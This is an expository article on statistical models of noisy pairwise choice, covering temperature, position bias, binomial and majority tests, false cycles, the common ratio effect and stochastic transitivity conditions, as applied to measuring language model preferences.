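# Statistical models of noisy pairwise choice for measuring the preferences of AI systems

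## Why a language model's choices vary and how pairwise experiments record them

A choice model is a formula for the probability that a chooser picks one of two options. Psychologists and economists developed such formulas to describe people, who often answer the same question differently on different days. Researchers now apply them to language models because these systems also give different answers to the same question. In a typical experiment, a researcher asks a language model to choose between two options, repeats this many times over many pairs, and uses the tallies to infer a ranking or a set of scores. This inference requires an assumption about how much of the variation in answers is noise and what kind of noise it is.

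Researchers measure the preferences of AI systems for several reasons. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, worry about what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that the risk from AI systems depends increasingly on their goals and values, and they use pairwise choices to look for both. Economists study these preferences because people already hand financial decisions to language models, and no instruction settles every tradeoff in advance. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, therefore set out to measure the default attitude to risk that models fall back on. AI welfare researchers ask whether things could go well or badly for an AI system itself. Many theories tie a being's welfare to the satisfaction of its preferences, so Tagliabue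 and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, treat choices as a possible measure of welfare, assuming the system has any.

A pattern of choices does not show that the system wants anything. Tagliabue and Dung concede that their tests give no strong evidence of preferences in a demanding sense that requires consciousness or a particular inner structure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, mean only that the behavior looks "as if" preference orderings had produced it. Some philosophers use a weaker standard, on which a system has beliefs and desires whenever assuming that it does, and that it is rational, predicts its actions well enough. The statistics work the same way on either view, and "preference" here means only a regularity in choices.

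### Preference, ranking and utility

When comparing options A and B, a chooser can prefer A to B, prefer B to A, or be indifferent. Preferences are complete if one of these holds for every pair. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Complete and transitive preferences rank the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. With three options and no ties, there are eight ways to answer the three pairwise questions. Six of them match a ranking. The other two are cycles, in which the chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse of all three.

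A utility function assigns each option a number, U, so that U(A) is greater than U(B) exactly when the chooser prefers A to B. Any ranking of a finite list has a utility function, because we can number the options from the bottom up, giving tied options the same number. A cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, has none, because U(A) > U(B) and U(B) > U(C) imply U(A) > U(C). A researcher who shows that choices fit a ranking has therefore also shown that a utility function can represent them.

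Utilities of this kind represent only the order of the options, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1. A researcher needs more information to claim that A beats B by a wider margin than B beats C. The Logit and Probit choice models estimate these margins from how often each option wins.

### From prompt to recorded answer

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." Each trial puts two of them into a fixed template. The prompt contains a statement that the options describe observations about the world, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", the two outcomes under separate labels, and an instruction to reply with a label only. Researchers call this a forced choice because the language model is told to pick exactly one of the two options.

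The researcher sends the prompt in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot affect this one. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. If the reply is a single letter, that draw decides the choice. A program looks up which outcome the letter stood for and adds one to that outcome's tally.

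In a more elaborate version, Chawla and colleagues took 50 items in each of four subject areas, or 1,225 pairs per area. They presented every pair in both orders under four wordings, with labels drawn at random from the alphabet. Their program discarded any reply that did not match one of the two labels. This is common practice, but when a language model often refuses to choose, the tally describes only the trials in which it did not refuse.

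Suppose a language model chooses between three outcomes, A, B and C, with 20 trials for each pair. It picks A over B 14 times, B over C 15 times and A over C 17 times. The choice probability P(A,B) is the chance that the model picks A when offered A and B. The estimates are 0.70 for P(A,B), 0.75 for P(B,C) and 0.85 for P(A,C). The majority choices all fit the ranking A, B, C. But a chooser who always acted on that ranking would have picked the higher-ranked outcome in all 20 trials for every pair, so a fixed ranking alone can't explain the choices. The estimates are also rough. If the true P(A,B) were 0.70, the model would pick A between 10 and 17 times in about 95% of sets of 20 trials.

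### What makes the answers differ

One source is the random draw, and its size depends on a setting called temperature. Suppose the two labels take up all the probability and the label for A scores higher than the label for B by a gap d. At temperature τ, the probability of A is

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)).

A score gap of 0.85 gives a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1, about 0.85 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.60 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so an option chosen 14 times out of 20 at temperature 1 is chosen all 20 times. A choice probability therefore depends on the temperature as well as the language model. Buchanan and Foster show that the formula is equivalent to adding independent random noise to each score and taking the largest total, with temperature as the scale of the noise.

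Experimenters use different temperatures. Mazeika and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran 20 trials per pair at temperature 0, ten in each order. Ten repeats of one prompt at temperature 0 should be almost identical, at least when the language model answers without reasoning first, so most of the information in those 20 trials comes from switching the order. Experimenters can't always control the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets.

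The prompt itself also makes choices vary. Many language models favour one position in the list. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, several language models nearly always chose the same position. Labels can also affect choices, and if the first option is always "A", the experimenter cannot separate a preference for the letter from a preference for first place. Wording matters too. Chawla and colleagues varied it by adding or dropping a role ("You are a professional comedian") and by asking the language model to "select" or to "determine" the funnier joke.

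Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they sample that text at random too. For each of 30 cases, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had a language model write several separate pieces of reasoning about an uncertain event, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, though the share may differ for forced choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined which action a language model favored at successive points in its reasoning. The favored action switched six times on average before it settled, and switches were about seven times as likely in the first tenth of the reasoning as in the last.

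Repeating a prompt averages out only what changes between repeats.

| Source of variation | Effect of repeating the same prompt | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of the answer | Averages it out | More repeats |
| Reasoning before the answer | Averages it out, if each repeat writes new reasoning | More repeats with new reasoning |
| Order of the options | Leaves it in every answer | Equal numbers of trials in both orders |
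| Labels | Leaves it in every answer | Labels drawn at random |
| Wording | Leaves it in every answer | Several wordings with the same meaning |

Suppose the language model picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. If A comes first in all of a thousand trials, the observed rate of choosing A will be close to 0.90, and the extra trials will only make the researcher more confident in a number that is partly an effect of position. If the researcher uses each order in half the trials, the rate will be close to 0.70. The effects of wording are harder to average out, since the result covers only the wordings the researcher tried.

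Averaging over orders can also hide the effect of order. Fourteen choices of A out of 20 might be seven out of ten in each order, or ten out of ten with A first and four out of ten with A second. In the extreme case, the language model gives the same letter whichever option it labels, and the average over both orders is exactly 0.50. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. They offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a choice between a car and $3,000, and it answered with the letter "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and it chose the car when the amount was $1,000. Together, these answers are good evidence that it was indifferent between the car and $3,000.

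An average of 0.50 across both orders does not always mean the same thing. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave language models 18 dilemmas about values. Claude Opus 4.8, accessed through the command-line program that comes with a subscription, mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. With reasoning switched on, this fell to 22%. A 0.50 obtained without reasoning could therefore mean that the model was balanced between the options or that its answer did not depend on them. Keeping a separate tally for each order and reporting both is an easy remedy. Experiments that deliberately vary order and wording give more evidence about the size of these effects.

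### Three ways to obtain a choice probability

The most direct method is to count repeated samples, as in the example with A, B and C. It works with any language model that answers questions, and the counts follow the same statistics as coin tosses. The standard error of an estimate of 0.70 is about 0.10 after 20 trials and about 0.05 after 80, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. Counting works worst for choice probabilities near 0 and 1. A tally of 20 out of 20 is compatible with any choice probability above about 0.86, so two pairs with quite different choice probabilities can both produce it.

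This happens often, because language models tend to concentrate their answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to name one destination for a traveler leaving Indianapolis. In 300 requests, it named two different destinations. When asked once to write out a whole distribution, it listed 35. The result shows how little repeated sampling reveals about options that are not favorites, although this open question is not a forced choice, and the distribution a language model writes down need not match what it would pick.

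Reading first-token probabilities avoids sampling error. The researcher runs the language model once on the prompt and reads the probability of each label as the next token, which thousands of samples would only approximate. The formula above then gives the probabilities at any other temperature. Buchanan and Foster used this method with seven open-weight language models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. For five models that companies run on their own servers, they relied mainly on repeated sampling.

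A language model's choices need not follow the Logit choice model, even though the software computes the probabilities with the same formula. Each pair has its own prompt and so its own gap between scores, and nothing in the computation ensures that the gaps for A against B, B against C and A against C fit one set of utilities. Buchanan and Foster make the same point about transitivity, which holds automatically within a single prompt but is an open question across several.

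First-token probabilities are an incomplete record of a language model's choices. Some of the probability may fall on tokens that are not labels, as roughly a quarter did for Llama 3.1 70B in Buchanan and Foster's experiment. The researcher then has to rescale the rest, which assumes that the missing probability would have split the same way. The method also cannot handle answers longer than one token, and the first token may be a poor guide to the full reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers for language models trained to follow instructions. It found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers, especially on sensitive questions where refusals were likely. Those models are now old, but the comparison is easy to repeat on newer ones.

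Language models that reason before answering pose a further problem, because their first token begins the reasoning rather than the answer. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) got around this by inserting an empty block of reasoning and reading the probabilities after it. In a preference experiment, this method measures the choice the model makes without reasoning, which may not be the choice its users see. Companies also restrict access to token probabilities. The hosted services in that paper returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens, and a developer quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, got an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the feature.

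In the last method, the language model writes out its reasoning before answering in each trial, and the researcher counts only the final answers. This comes closest to how people use current language models, and it can change the results a lot. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether improving an option ever made a language model choose it less often. For the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of tests with no such reversal rose from 25% without reasoning to 58% with it.

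The price is more computing per trial and a less informative tally. If r stands for one possible piece of reasoning, the choice probability is an average over all of them:

P(A,B) = Σ P(r) × P(A,B given r).

A language model can choose A with probability 0.70 because every piece of reasoning leaves it 70% likely to pick A, or because 70% of the pieces lead firmly to A and 30% lead firmly to B. Both would produce 14 choices of A in 20 trials about equally often, and no number of complete trials will tell them apart. Smolin and Wilder's design can distinguish them by keeping one piece of reasoning fixed, sampling the answer several times after it, and then doing the same with another piece. If the answers agree within each piece and differ between pieces, the variation comes from the reasoning.

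## Counting repeated choices: majority and modal tests

The simplest way to analyze repeated choices is to count them. For each pair, the researcher treats the option that the language model picked in more than half of the trials, called the majority choice, as the preferred one. The earlier tallies of 14 out of 20 for A over B, 15 for B over C and 17 for A over C give the ranking A, B, C. This rule needs no formula linking choice probabilities to utilities, but it can give the wrong preference if the researcher ran too few trials or if the option chosen more often does not have the higher utility.

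### The binomial test

If P(A,B) is exactly 0.50, the language model's choices behave like tosses of a fair coin. The binomial test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a tally at least as lopsided as the observed one. The chance of exactly k choices of A in n trials is

C(n,k) × 0.5^n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. For 20 trials, adding up this formula from k = 14 to k = 20 gives 0.058. A tally of six or fewer would be equally lopsided in the other direction, so the researcher doubles the result and gets a two-sided p-value of 0.115. The p-value is 0.041 for 15 choices out of 20 and 0.003 for 17.

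At the conventional significance threshold of p < 0.05, the language model prefers B to C and A to C, but the evidence on A and B is inconclusive. This does not show that the model is indifferent between A and B, because 14 choices of A would be the most likely count if the true P(A,B) were 0.70.

Even this reading is lenient, because the researcher ran three tests, each with its own chance of a false alarm. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.017, and only the preference for A over C passes. Without a correction, a language model that was indifferent about every pair could produce about 60 significant majorities per subject area in an experiment the size of Chawla and colleagues', which had 1,225 pairs in each area.

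The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real majority. Researchers often aim for 80%. If the true choice probability is p, the number of trials this takes is roughly

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

| True choice probability | Trials per pair for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | about 783 |
| 0.60 | about 194 |
| 0.70 | about 47 |
| 0.80 | about 20 |

Halving the distance between the true choice probability and 0.50 roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect a preference. With 20 trials and a true probability of 0.70, the test reaches significance only 42% of the time, so the inconclusive result for A and B would be unsurprising even if the preference is real.

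Random answers weaken the test but don't reverse its result. Language models often refuse to choose in difficult cases, and Chawla and colleagues report that they may then state that they are picking at random. The lapse rate is the share of trials answered at random. Suppose a language model has a lapse rate of 40% and picks A in 80% of its other trials. The observed rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. A still has the majority, but the test now needs about 59 trials to reach 80% power, instead of 20.

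The test also assumes that the trials are independent. The model can write new reasoning for each trial without violating this assumption, because each trial is then a fresh draw from the same process. Temperature 0 is a problem because it makes repeats of one prompt nearly identical. If a language model picks A in all 20 trials of a design like that of Ajayi and colleagues, the binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.000002. But the researcher has something closer to two observations, one for each order of the options, and two flips of a fair coin match half the time.

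### How sampling error creates false cycles

Suppose a language model ranks A above B above C and picks the higher-ranked option with probability 0.6 in every pair. A researcher runs nine trials per pair and records the majority choice for each. Each majority matches the model's ranking with probability 0.73, the chance that the model picks the higher-ranked option in at least five of the nine trials.

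The three majorities form a cycle if A beats B and B beats C but C beats A. This takes two correct majorities and one wrong one, with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.14. They also form a cycle if B beats A and C beats B but A beats C, which has probability 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.05. Together, about 20% of triples come out cyclic even though the language model has a consistent ranking. In general the probability of a cycle is q(1 − q), where q is the chance that each majority is correct. This is at most 25%, the rate for coin tossing, so nine trials on close pairs produce cycles almost as often as chance would.

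Fifty items form 19,600 triples. If one in ten were this close, sampling error alone would produce nearly 400 cycles. With 49 trials per pair instead of 9, each majority in these close triples would be correct about 92% of the time, and the rate of false cycles would fall to about 7%.

The same error can hide a real cycle. If a language model favors A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6, an experiment with nine trials per pair will show a cycle only 41% of the time. A cycle is therefore only about twice as likely to appear with this model as with the one that has a ranking. To establish a particular cycle, a researcher needs a significant majority in each of its three pairs, or a single test of all the pairs together.

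### Majorities and average utility

The majority choice may also have the lower average utility, and more trials cannot fix this. Economists usually describe noisy choice with random utility models, in which each option's utility in a given trial is its average plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. Let D be the utility of A minus the utility of B in a trial. The chooser picks A whenever D is above zero, so a majority for A means that the median of D is positive, but its average could still be negative.

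The median and the average of D have the same sign if the noise in D is symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to raise D by a given amount as to lower it by that amount. This is often the case. For example, if the noise in A's utility and the noise in B's are independent and follow the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing, so the noise in the difference is symmetric even when the noise in each option is not. The noise in D is symmetric in both logit and probit, so the majority rule and these models identify the same option as having the higher average utility.

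Suppose that D is −0.1 in 70% of trials and +0.567 in the other 30%. The average of D is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.567, or about +0.10, so A has the higher average utility, but B wins 70% of the trials. A language model could behave like this if its reasoning usually made B look slightly better but turned up a consideration that made A look much better in 30% of trials. Counting wins over a thousand trials would make the researcher more certain that B wins most often, but would not show that A has the higher average utility.

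Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, state the general result, which specialists already knew. If the noise can take any form, choice probabilities alone reveal no preference between any two options. Any tally of choices between A and B is consistent with A being better on average under one pattern of noise and with B being better under another. The paper also shows that the time each choice took can sometimes reveal the preference without an assumption about the noise.

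In their example, a chooser whose attitude to risk fluctuates picks between 1 unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. The utility of an amount x is x^α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 for each choice. The chooser takes the certain unit whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. Yet the gamble's utility is about 0.05 higher on average, because it is much higher than the certain unit's when α is large.

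This example depends on how we compare utilities across different values of α. The calculation sets the utility of 1 unit of money to 1 for every α. If we instead divide each utility by 20^α, so that 20 units always have a utility of 1, every choice stays the same, but the certain option now has the higher average utility, by about 0.046. When the utility function changes from trial to trial, "higher average utility" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a scale. The same objection applies to the case with D equal to −0.1 or +0.567, unless the researcher has a reason to think that utilities in different trials share one scale. A researcher who only wants to predict what the language model will usually pick can ignore the issue and use the majority choice. The issue matters more to someone who wants to use choices as a measure of welfare.

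Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, found that two kinds of noise can together reverse the majority choice even when each is symmetric. Their chooser can take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Utility is again x^α, with α varying evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, so the chooser prefers the certain $5 in 60% of trials. When random response error is added using the Logit formula, the chooser picks the gamble 53% of the time. This happens because the certain $5 is better by at most about 0.66 units of utility, which errors often overturn, while the gamble can be better by up to 3 units, which errors rarely overturn.

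The same mechanism complicates comparisons between choosers. In another of their examples, one person takes the gamble in 53% of trials and another in 47%. The first person could still be the more cautious of the two. If the first person's tastes fluctuate more, their typical value of α could be about 0.90, against 0.95 for the second person. Two language models could likewise have different majority choices because they differ in the size of their noise, even if their typical preferences are the same.

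### Modal answers when a language model can decline to choose

The modal answer is the most frequent one. In a forced choice between two options, it is also the majority choice unless there is a tie. When a language model can give more than two answers, the modal answer may not have a majority.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models could choose either value or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of replies, depending on the model. Because the models ran at a deterministic setting, the percentages measure the share of questions that got a neutral answer, not how often a model would answer neutrally if asked the same question repeatedly.

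Suppose repeated trials of one question give 7 answers of A, 3 of B and 10 of "Depends". The modal answer is "Depends", but its 10-to-7 lead over A has a p-value of 0.63 and could easily be due to chance. If the researcher drops the neutral answers, A leads B by 7 to 3, with a p-value of 0.34. Neither test gives strong evidence of a preference, and the second uses only half of the answers.

Suppose a language model picks A seven times, B three times and a neutral answer ten times. We can infer that it would pick A 70% of the time in a forced choice only if adding or removing an answer leaves the ratio between the other answers unchanged, a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the ten neutral trials would have split two for A and eight for B, the forced-choice tally would be 9 to 11 and B would have the majority. Buchanan and Foster tested language models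 against six conditions of rational choice, and the models satisfied this one least well. The extra options in those tests were investments, so the size of the problem may differ for an answer like "Depends", but there is little reason to expect it to disappear.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers, and this improved their predictions. They ranked 16 values by the remaining answers and compared the ranking with the same language model's choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the question about values was a forced choice and about 0.7 when neutral answers were allowed and then dropped. This is probably because many of the forced answers came from pairs on which the language model had no settled preference. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlations for many language models fell to around zero or below,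 because too few definite choices remained to rank the values. It is therefore useful to run both versions, because the forced choice gives an answer for every pair and the version with neutral answers indicates which of those answers deserve weight.

### Modal patterns across several pairs

Researchers also use "modal" for the most frequent pattern of answers across several questions. With three options, a pattern consists of the answers to all three pairwise questions. The most frequent ranking can conflict with the majority choices on individual pairs.

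Suppose that in each trial a language model follows one of three rankings without error. It follows A, B, C in 35% of trials, B, C, A in 33% and C, A, B in 32%. The modal ranking is A, B, C. A beats B under the first and third rankings, so P(A,B) is 0.35 + 0.32 = 0.67. Similarly, P(B,C) is 0.68 and P(C,A) is 0.65. The majority choices therefore form a cycle, even though the model followed a consistent ranking in every trial, and more trials would not remove it. The modal ranking also has a weakness, because the model followed some other ranking in 65% of trials.

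An experimenter who asks each person all three questions can see each person's pattern of answers and find the most frequent one. Each call to a language model usually starts a new conversation and asks about one pair, so it records a single answer instead of a pattern, and nothing in the data links an answer about A and B to an answer about B and C.

Tallying choices by pair loses information about how often the language model follows each ranking. Suppose P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) are all 0.60. The model might follow the ranking A, B, C in 60% of calls and the reverse, C, B, A, in 40%. It might instead follow A, B, C in only 20% of calls, with A, C, B and B, C, A at 40% each. Both mixtures produce the same choice probabilities, but A, B, C is the most common ranking in the first and the least common of the three in the second.

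If we assume that every call follows a ranking without error, the pairwise probabilities sometimes limit which mixtures of rankings are possible. In the example with tallies of 14, 15 and 17 out of 20, taking the estimates at face value, the ranking A, B, C must account for between 45% and 60% of calls, so it is the modal ranking under any mixture that fits. The three probabilities in the cyclic example fit only the mixture described above. Both results depend on the assumption. If the three answers in the cyclic example were independent of one another, the most frequent pattern would be the cycle, at 0.67 × 0.68 × 0.65, or about 30%. Separate calls cannot distinguish a language model that switches between rankings from one that has a single noisy and cyclic set of preferences.

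Asking all three questions in one prompt would record a pattern, but the language model can see its earlier answers and may make later ones fit them. The pattern could therefore be more consistent than the choices the model makes in separate prompts.

### Testing expected utility with paired choices

Economists have argued over majority and modal tests mainly in connection with expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one question is a choice between $8 for certain and an 80% chance of $10. A second question divides both chances by four, so the choice is between a 25% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $10. If the utility U of winning nothing is 0, an expected-utility chooser takes the certain $8 when U($8) > 0.8 × U($10). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × U($8) > 0.2 × U($10), which is the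 condition for taking the $8 option in the second question. The chooser should therefore take the $8 option in both questions or the $10 option in both.

Many people take the certain $8 but switch to the $10 option when the odds shrink. Economists call this the common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the best-known experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that 80% of subjects chose the certain amount and 65% chose the riskier option at reduced odds. They called this pair of majority choices the modal pattern and concluded that expected utility theory was wrong.

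The majority choices in two questions do not always form the modal pattern. If 55% of people take the certain amount in the first question and 55% take the riskier option at reduced odds in the second, as few as 10% may do both, with 45% taking the safer option twice and 45% taking the riskier one twice. Kahneman and Tversky's majorities were large enough to rule this out if the same people answered both questions. In that case, at least 45% must have switched from the certain amount to the riskier option, and no other pattern could have exceeded 35%.

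Let P₁ be the probability of taking the $8 option at full odds and P₂ the probability of taking it at reduced odds. Researchers have often tested whether P₁ equals P₂, which *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) calls the weak paired choice test. When choices are random, this test can wrongly reject expected utility theory, because cutting the odds to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, while the noise may stay the same size. Under Logit, a difference of 1 makes P₁ equal to 0.73 and a difference of 0.25 makes P₂ equal to 0.56, so an expected-utility chooser would appear to move toward the $10 option.

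McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that we can learn little about people's underlying preferences from existing choices unless we make strong assumptions about noise. They instead asked 900 participants for valuations, the amounts of money that would make two options equally good. They found no systematic preference of the kind that would explain the common ratio effect.

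Echenique and Tserenjigmid defend paired choices with a stricter criterion, the strong paired choice test, which rejects expected utility only if P₁ and P₂ fall on opposite sides of one half. The Logit chooser above passes because 0.73 and 0.56 are both majorities for the $8 option. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that an expected-utility chooser passes under a wide range of assumptions about noise, including many in which the weak test fails. The basic requirement is that the chooser picks the option with the higher expected utility at least half the time.

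McGranaghan and colleagues applied the test to 143 earlier experiments on the common ratio effect. The weak test found the effect in 79% of them. The strong test found it in 41% and the opposite reversal in 7%. The 41% is based on observed shares, so an experiment with a bare majority on each question counts as much as Kahneman and Tversky's. Still, sampling error can't easily explain the gap between 41% and 7%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, the strong test found the effect and its opposite in 10% of cases each.

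A better objection is that most of these experiments pooled answers from many people. Suppose that 60% of a population prefers the $8 option, taking it every time at full odds and 58% of the time at reduced odds. The other 40% prefer the $10 option, taking it slightly more than half the time at full odds and every time at reduced odds. Each person's choices satisfy the strong test, but the pooled choices give P₁ of about 0.80 and P₂ of about 0.35, which are Kahneman and Tversky's numbers.

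McGranaghan and colleagues allow for mixtures like this, and by their criterion most of the 143 experiments are compatible with expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the criterion is too lenient to be useful. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which a chooser followed prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's rival to expected utility, and made 100 choices per question. The criterion rejected expected utility in 3 of these experiments, while the strong test rejected it in 9,727.

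O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, met the same problem when they compared choices with valuations. If the only requirement is that each person's two probabilities fall on the same side of one half, the totals for a population can take almost any values. Even their strongest assumptions allowed half of all possible combinations, and they could statistically reject stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments. Data that linked each person's choices to their own valuations were far more informative. With these data, and assuming normally distributed noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data.

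It helps to ask each person the same question many times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students answer 18 pairs of gambles 11 times each. Every student was inconsistent at least once. By majority choice, 84% of students preferred the certain amount and 58% preferred the riskier option at reduced odds. The result also held in an analysis of response times that requires no assumption about the shape of the noise. One student chose the riskier option 6 times out of 11, which counts as a preference under the majority rule. The response-time analysis showed no preference, and a binomial test would not have shown one either, because significance requires 10 matching choices out of 11.

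Bhatia and Loomes raise a criticism that applies even to one person's repeated choices. Their chooser has expected utility preferences on average, but the weight given to each probability fluctuates from trial to trial. Together with response errors, these fluctuations produce a majority for the certain $8 and another for the $10 option at reduced odds, so the chooser fails the strong test. The effect is tiny with their settings. The certain $8 wins about 52.5% of the time and the $10 option at reduced odds about 50.3%, a majority that would take around 170,000 trials to detect. Noise of this kind could not plausibly produce majorities of 80% and 65%, though larger fluctuations could have a larger effect.

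Bhatia and Loomes disagree with Echenique and Tserenjigmid because they define unbiased noise differently. In Bhatia and Loomes's example, the noise is symmetric in a parameter that controls how the chooser weighs probabilities. The weight on an 80% chance then ranges from 0.62 to 0.90, so it falls further below 0.80 than it rises above. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's proofs cover errors that are symmetric in the perceived probability itself. On their view, a chooser who underweights an 80% chance on average does not have expected utility preferences with harmless noise, and a test that detects the difference is working properly.

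A researcher can run the strong test on a language model with hundreds of calls per question, without pooling different respondents. This removes the population problem only if all the calls express the same preferences. If they follow several rankings, the tallies behave like those of a mixed population, and P₁ = 0.80 with P₂ = 0.35 could again occur even if each ranking satisfied expected utility.

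The test also needs more trials than a test of a single majority. If the true values of P₁ and P₂ are 0.60 and 0.40, 194 trials per question give each binomial test 80% power, but both tests succeed in only 64% of experiments. For both to succeed in 80% of experiments, each question needs about 254 trials.

The choice of gambles matters as much as the number of trials. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested a chooser with prospect-theory preferences on 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. The chooser's preference reversed in only 383 of them, and in all of those the certain amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. A researcher who tries one arbitrary pair of questions on a language model will therefore probably find no reversal, even if the model's preferences violate expected utility. It is better to vary the certain amount in small steps around the gamble's expected value and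 repeat the test at each step.

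## Testing for a consistent ranking without assuming a noise distribution

The options chosen most often in each pair may not form a consistent ranking. Mathematical psychologists have derived several conditions that choice probabilities must meet if they come from a ranking. Each condition is a set of inequalities, so a researcher can test it without assuming a particular noise distribution. The conditions differ in how strict they are and in the kind of chooser they describe.

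### Conditions on three choice probabilities

The mildest condition, weak stochastic transitivity, requires the majority choices to contain no cycles. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 0.5, then P(A,C) must be too. When every triple of options meets this condition, we can give each option a utility such that, in any pair, the option with the higher utility is chosen at least half the time.

Two stronger versions start from the same premise. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C), and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger. The strong version makes sense if a chooser becomes more reliable as the difference in utility grows, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) covers choice models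 in which P(A,B) is an increasing function of U(A) − U(B), all of which satisfy the strong condition. They include Logit, and also Probit when every option has the same amount of noise. A real violation of strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out both, whatever the utilities.

Replacing 0.5 with a higher threshold also makes the test stricter. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, argue that 0.5 suits people, who guess and get tired, while a language model computes a definite probability for each answer. Their strictest threshold, 0.9, requires a language model to choose in line with a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

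The last condition drops the idea of a single ranking. Suppose a chooser's utilities can change in any way from one choice to the next, as long as two options never tie. Each draw of utilities then puts the options in some order, and P(A,B) is the total probability of the orders that place A above B. If C comes out above A in one of these orders, then B must be above A or C must be above B. The chance of the first event therefore can't exceed the sum of the chances of the other two:

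1 − P(A,C) ≤ (1 − P(A,B)) + (1 − P(B,C)).

Rearranging gives the random utility condition, also called the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

If a chooser picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The same constraint must hold when we swap the labels, so for three options, P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) must lie between 0 and 1.

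The table applies each condition to four sets of values for P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C). The first set comes from the earlier tallies of 14, 15 and 17 out of 20.

| Condition | 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | meets | meets | fails | meets |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | meets | fails | fails | fails |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | meets | fails | fails | fails |
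| 0.9 threshold | fails | fails | fails | meets |
| Random utility | meets | fails | meets | fails |

The running example meets every condition except the 0.9 threshold, but only narrowly. If 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85 were the true choice probabilities, an experiment with 20 trials per pair would still produce tallies that violate strong stochastic transitivity about 21% of the time.

The second and third sets come from *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026). They show that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor random utility implies the other. When the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 1, 1 and 0.5, the majority choices contain no cycle, but random utility fails because a chooser that always ranks A above B and B above C must also always rank A above C. Language models can easily produce this pattern. At temperature 0, a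 model might choose A over B and B over C in both presentation orders, but pick whichever option comes first when offered A and C. Averaging the two orders then gives 1, 1 and 0.5.

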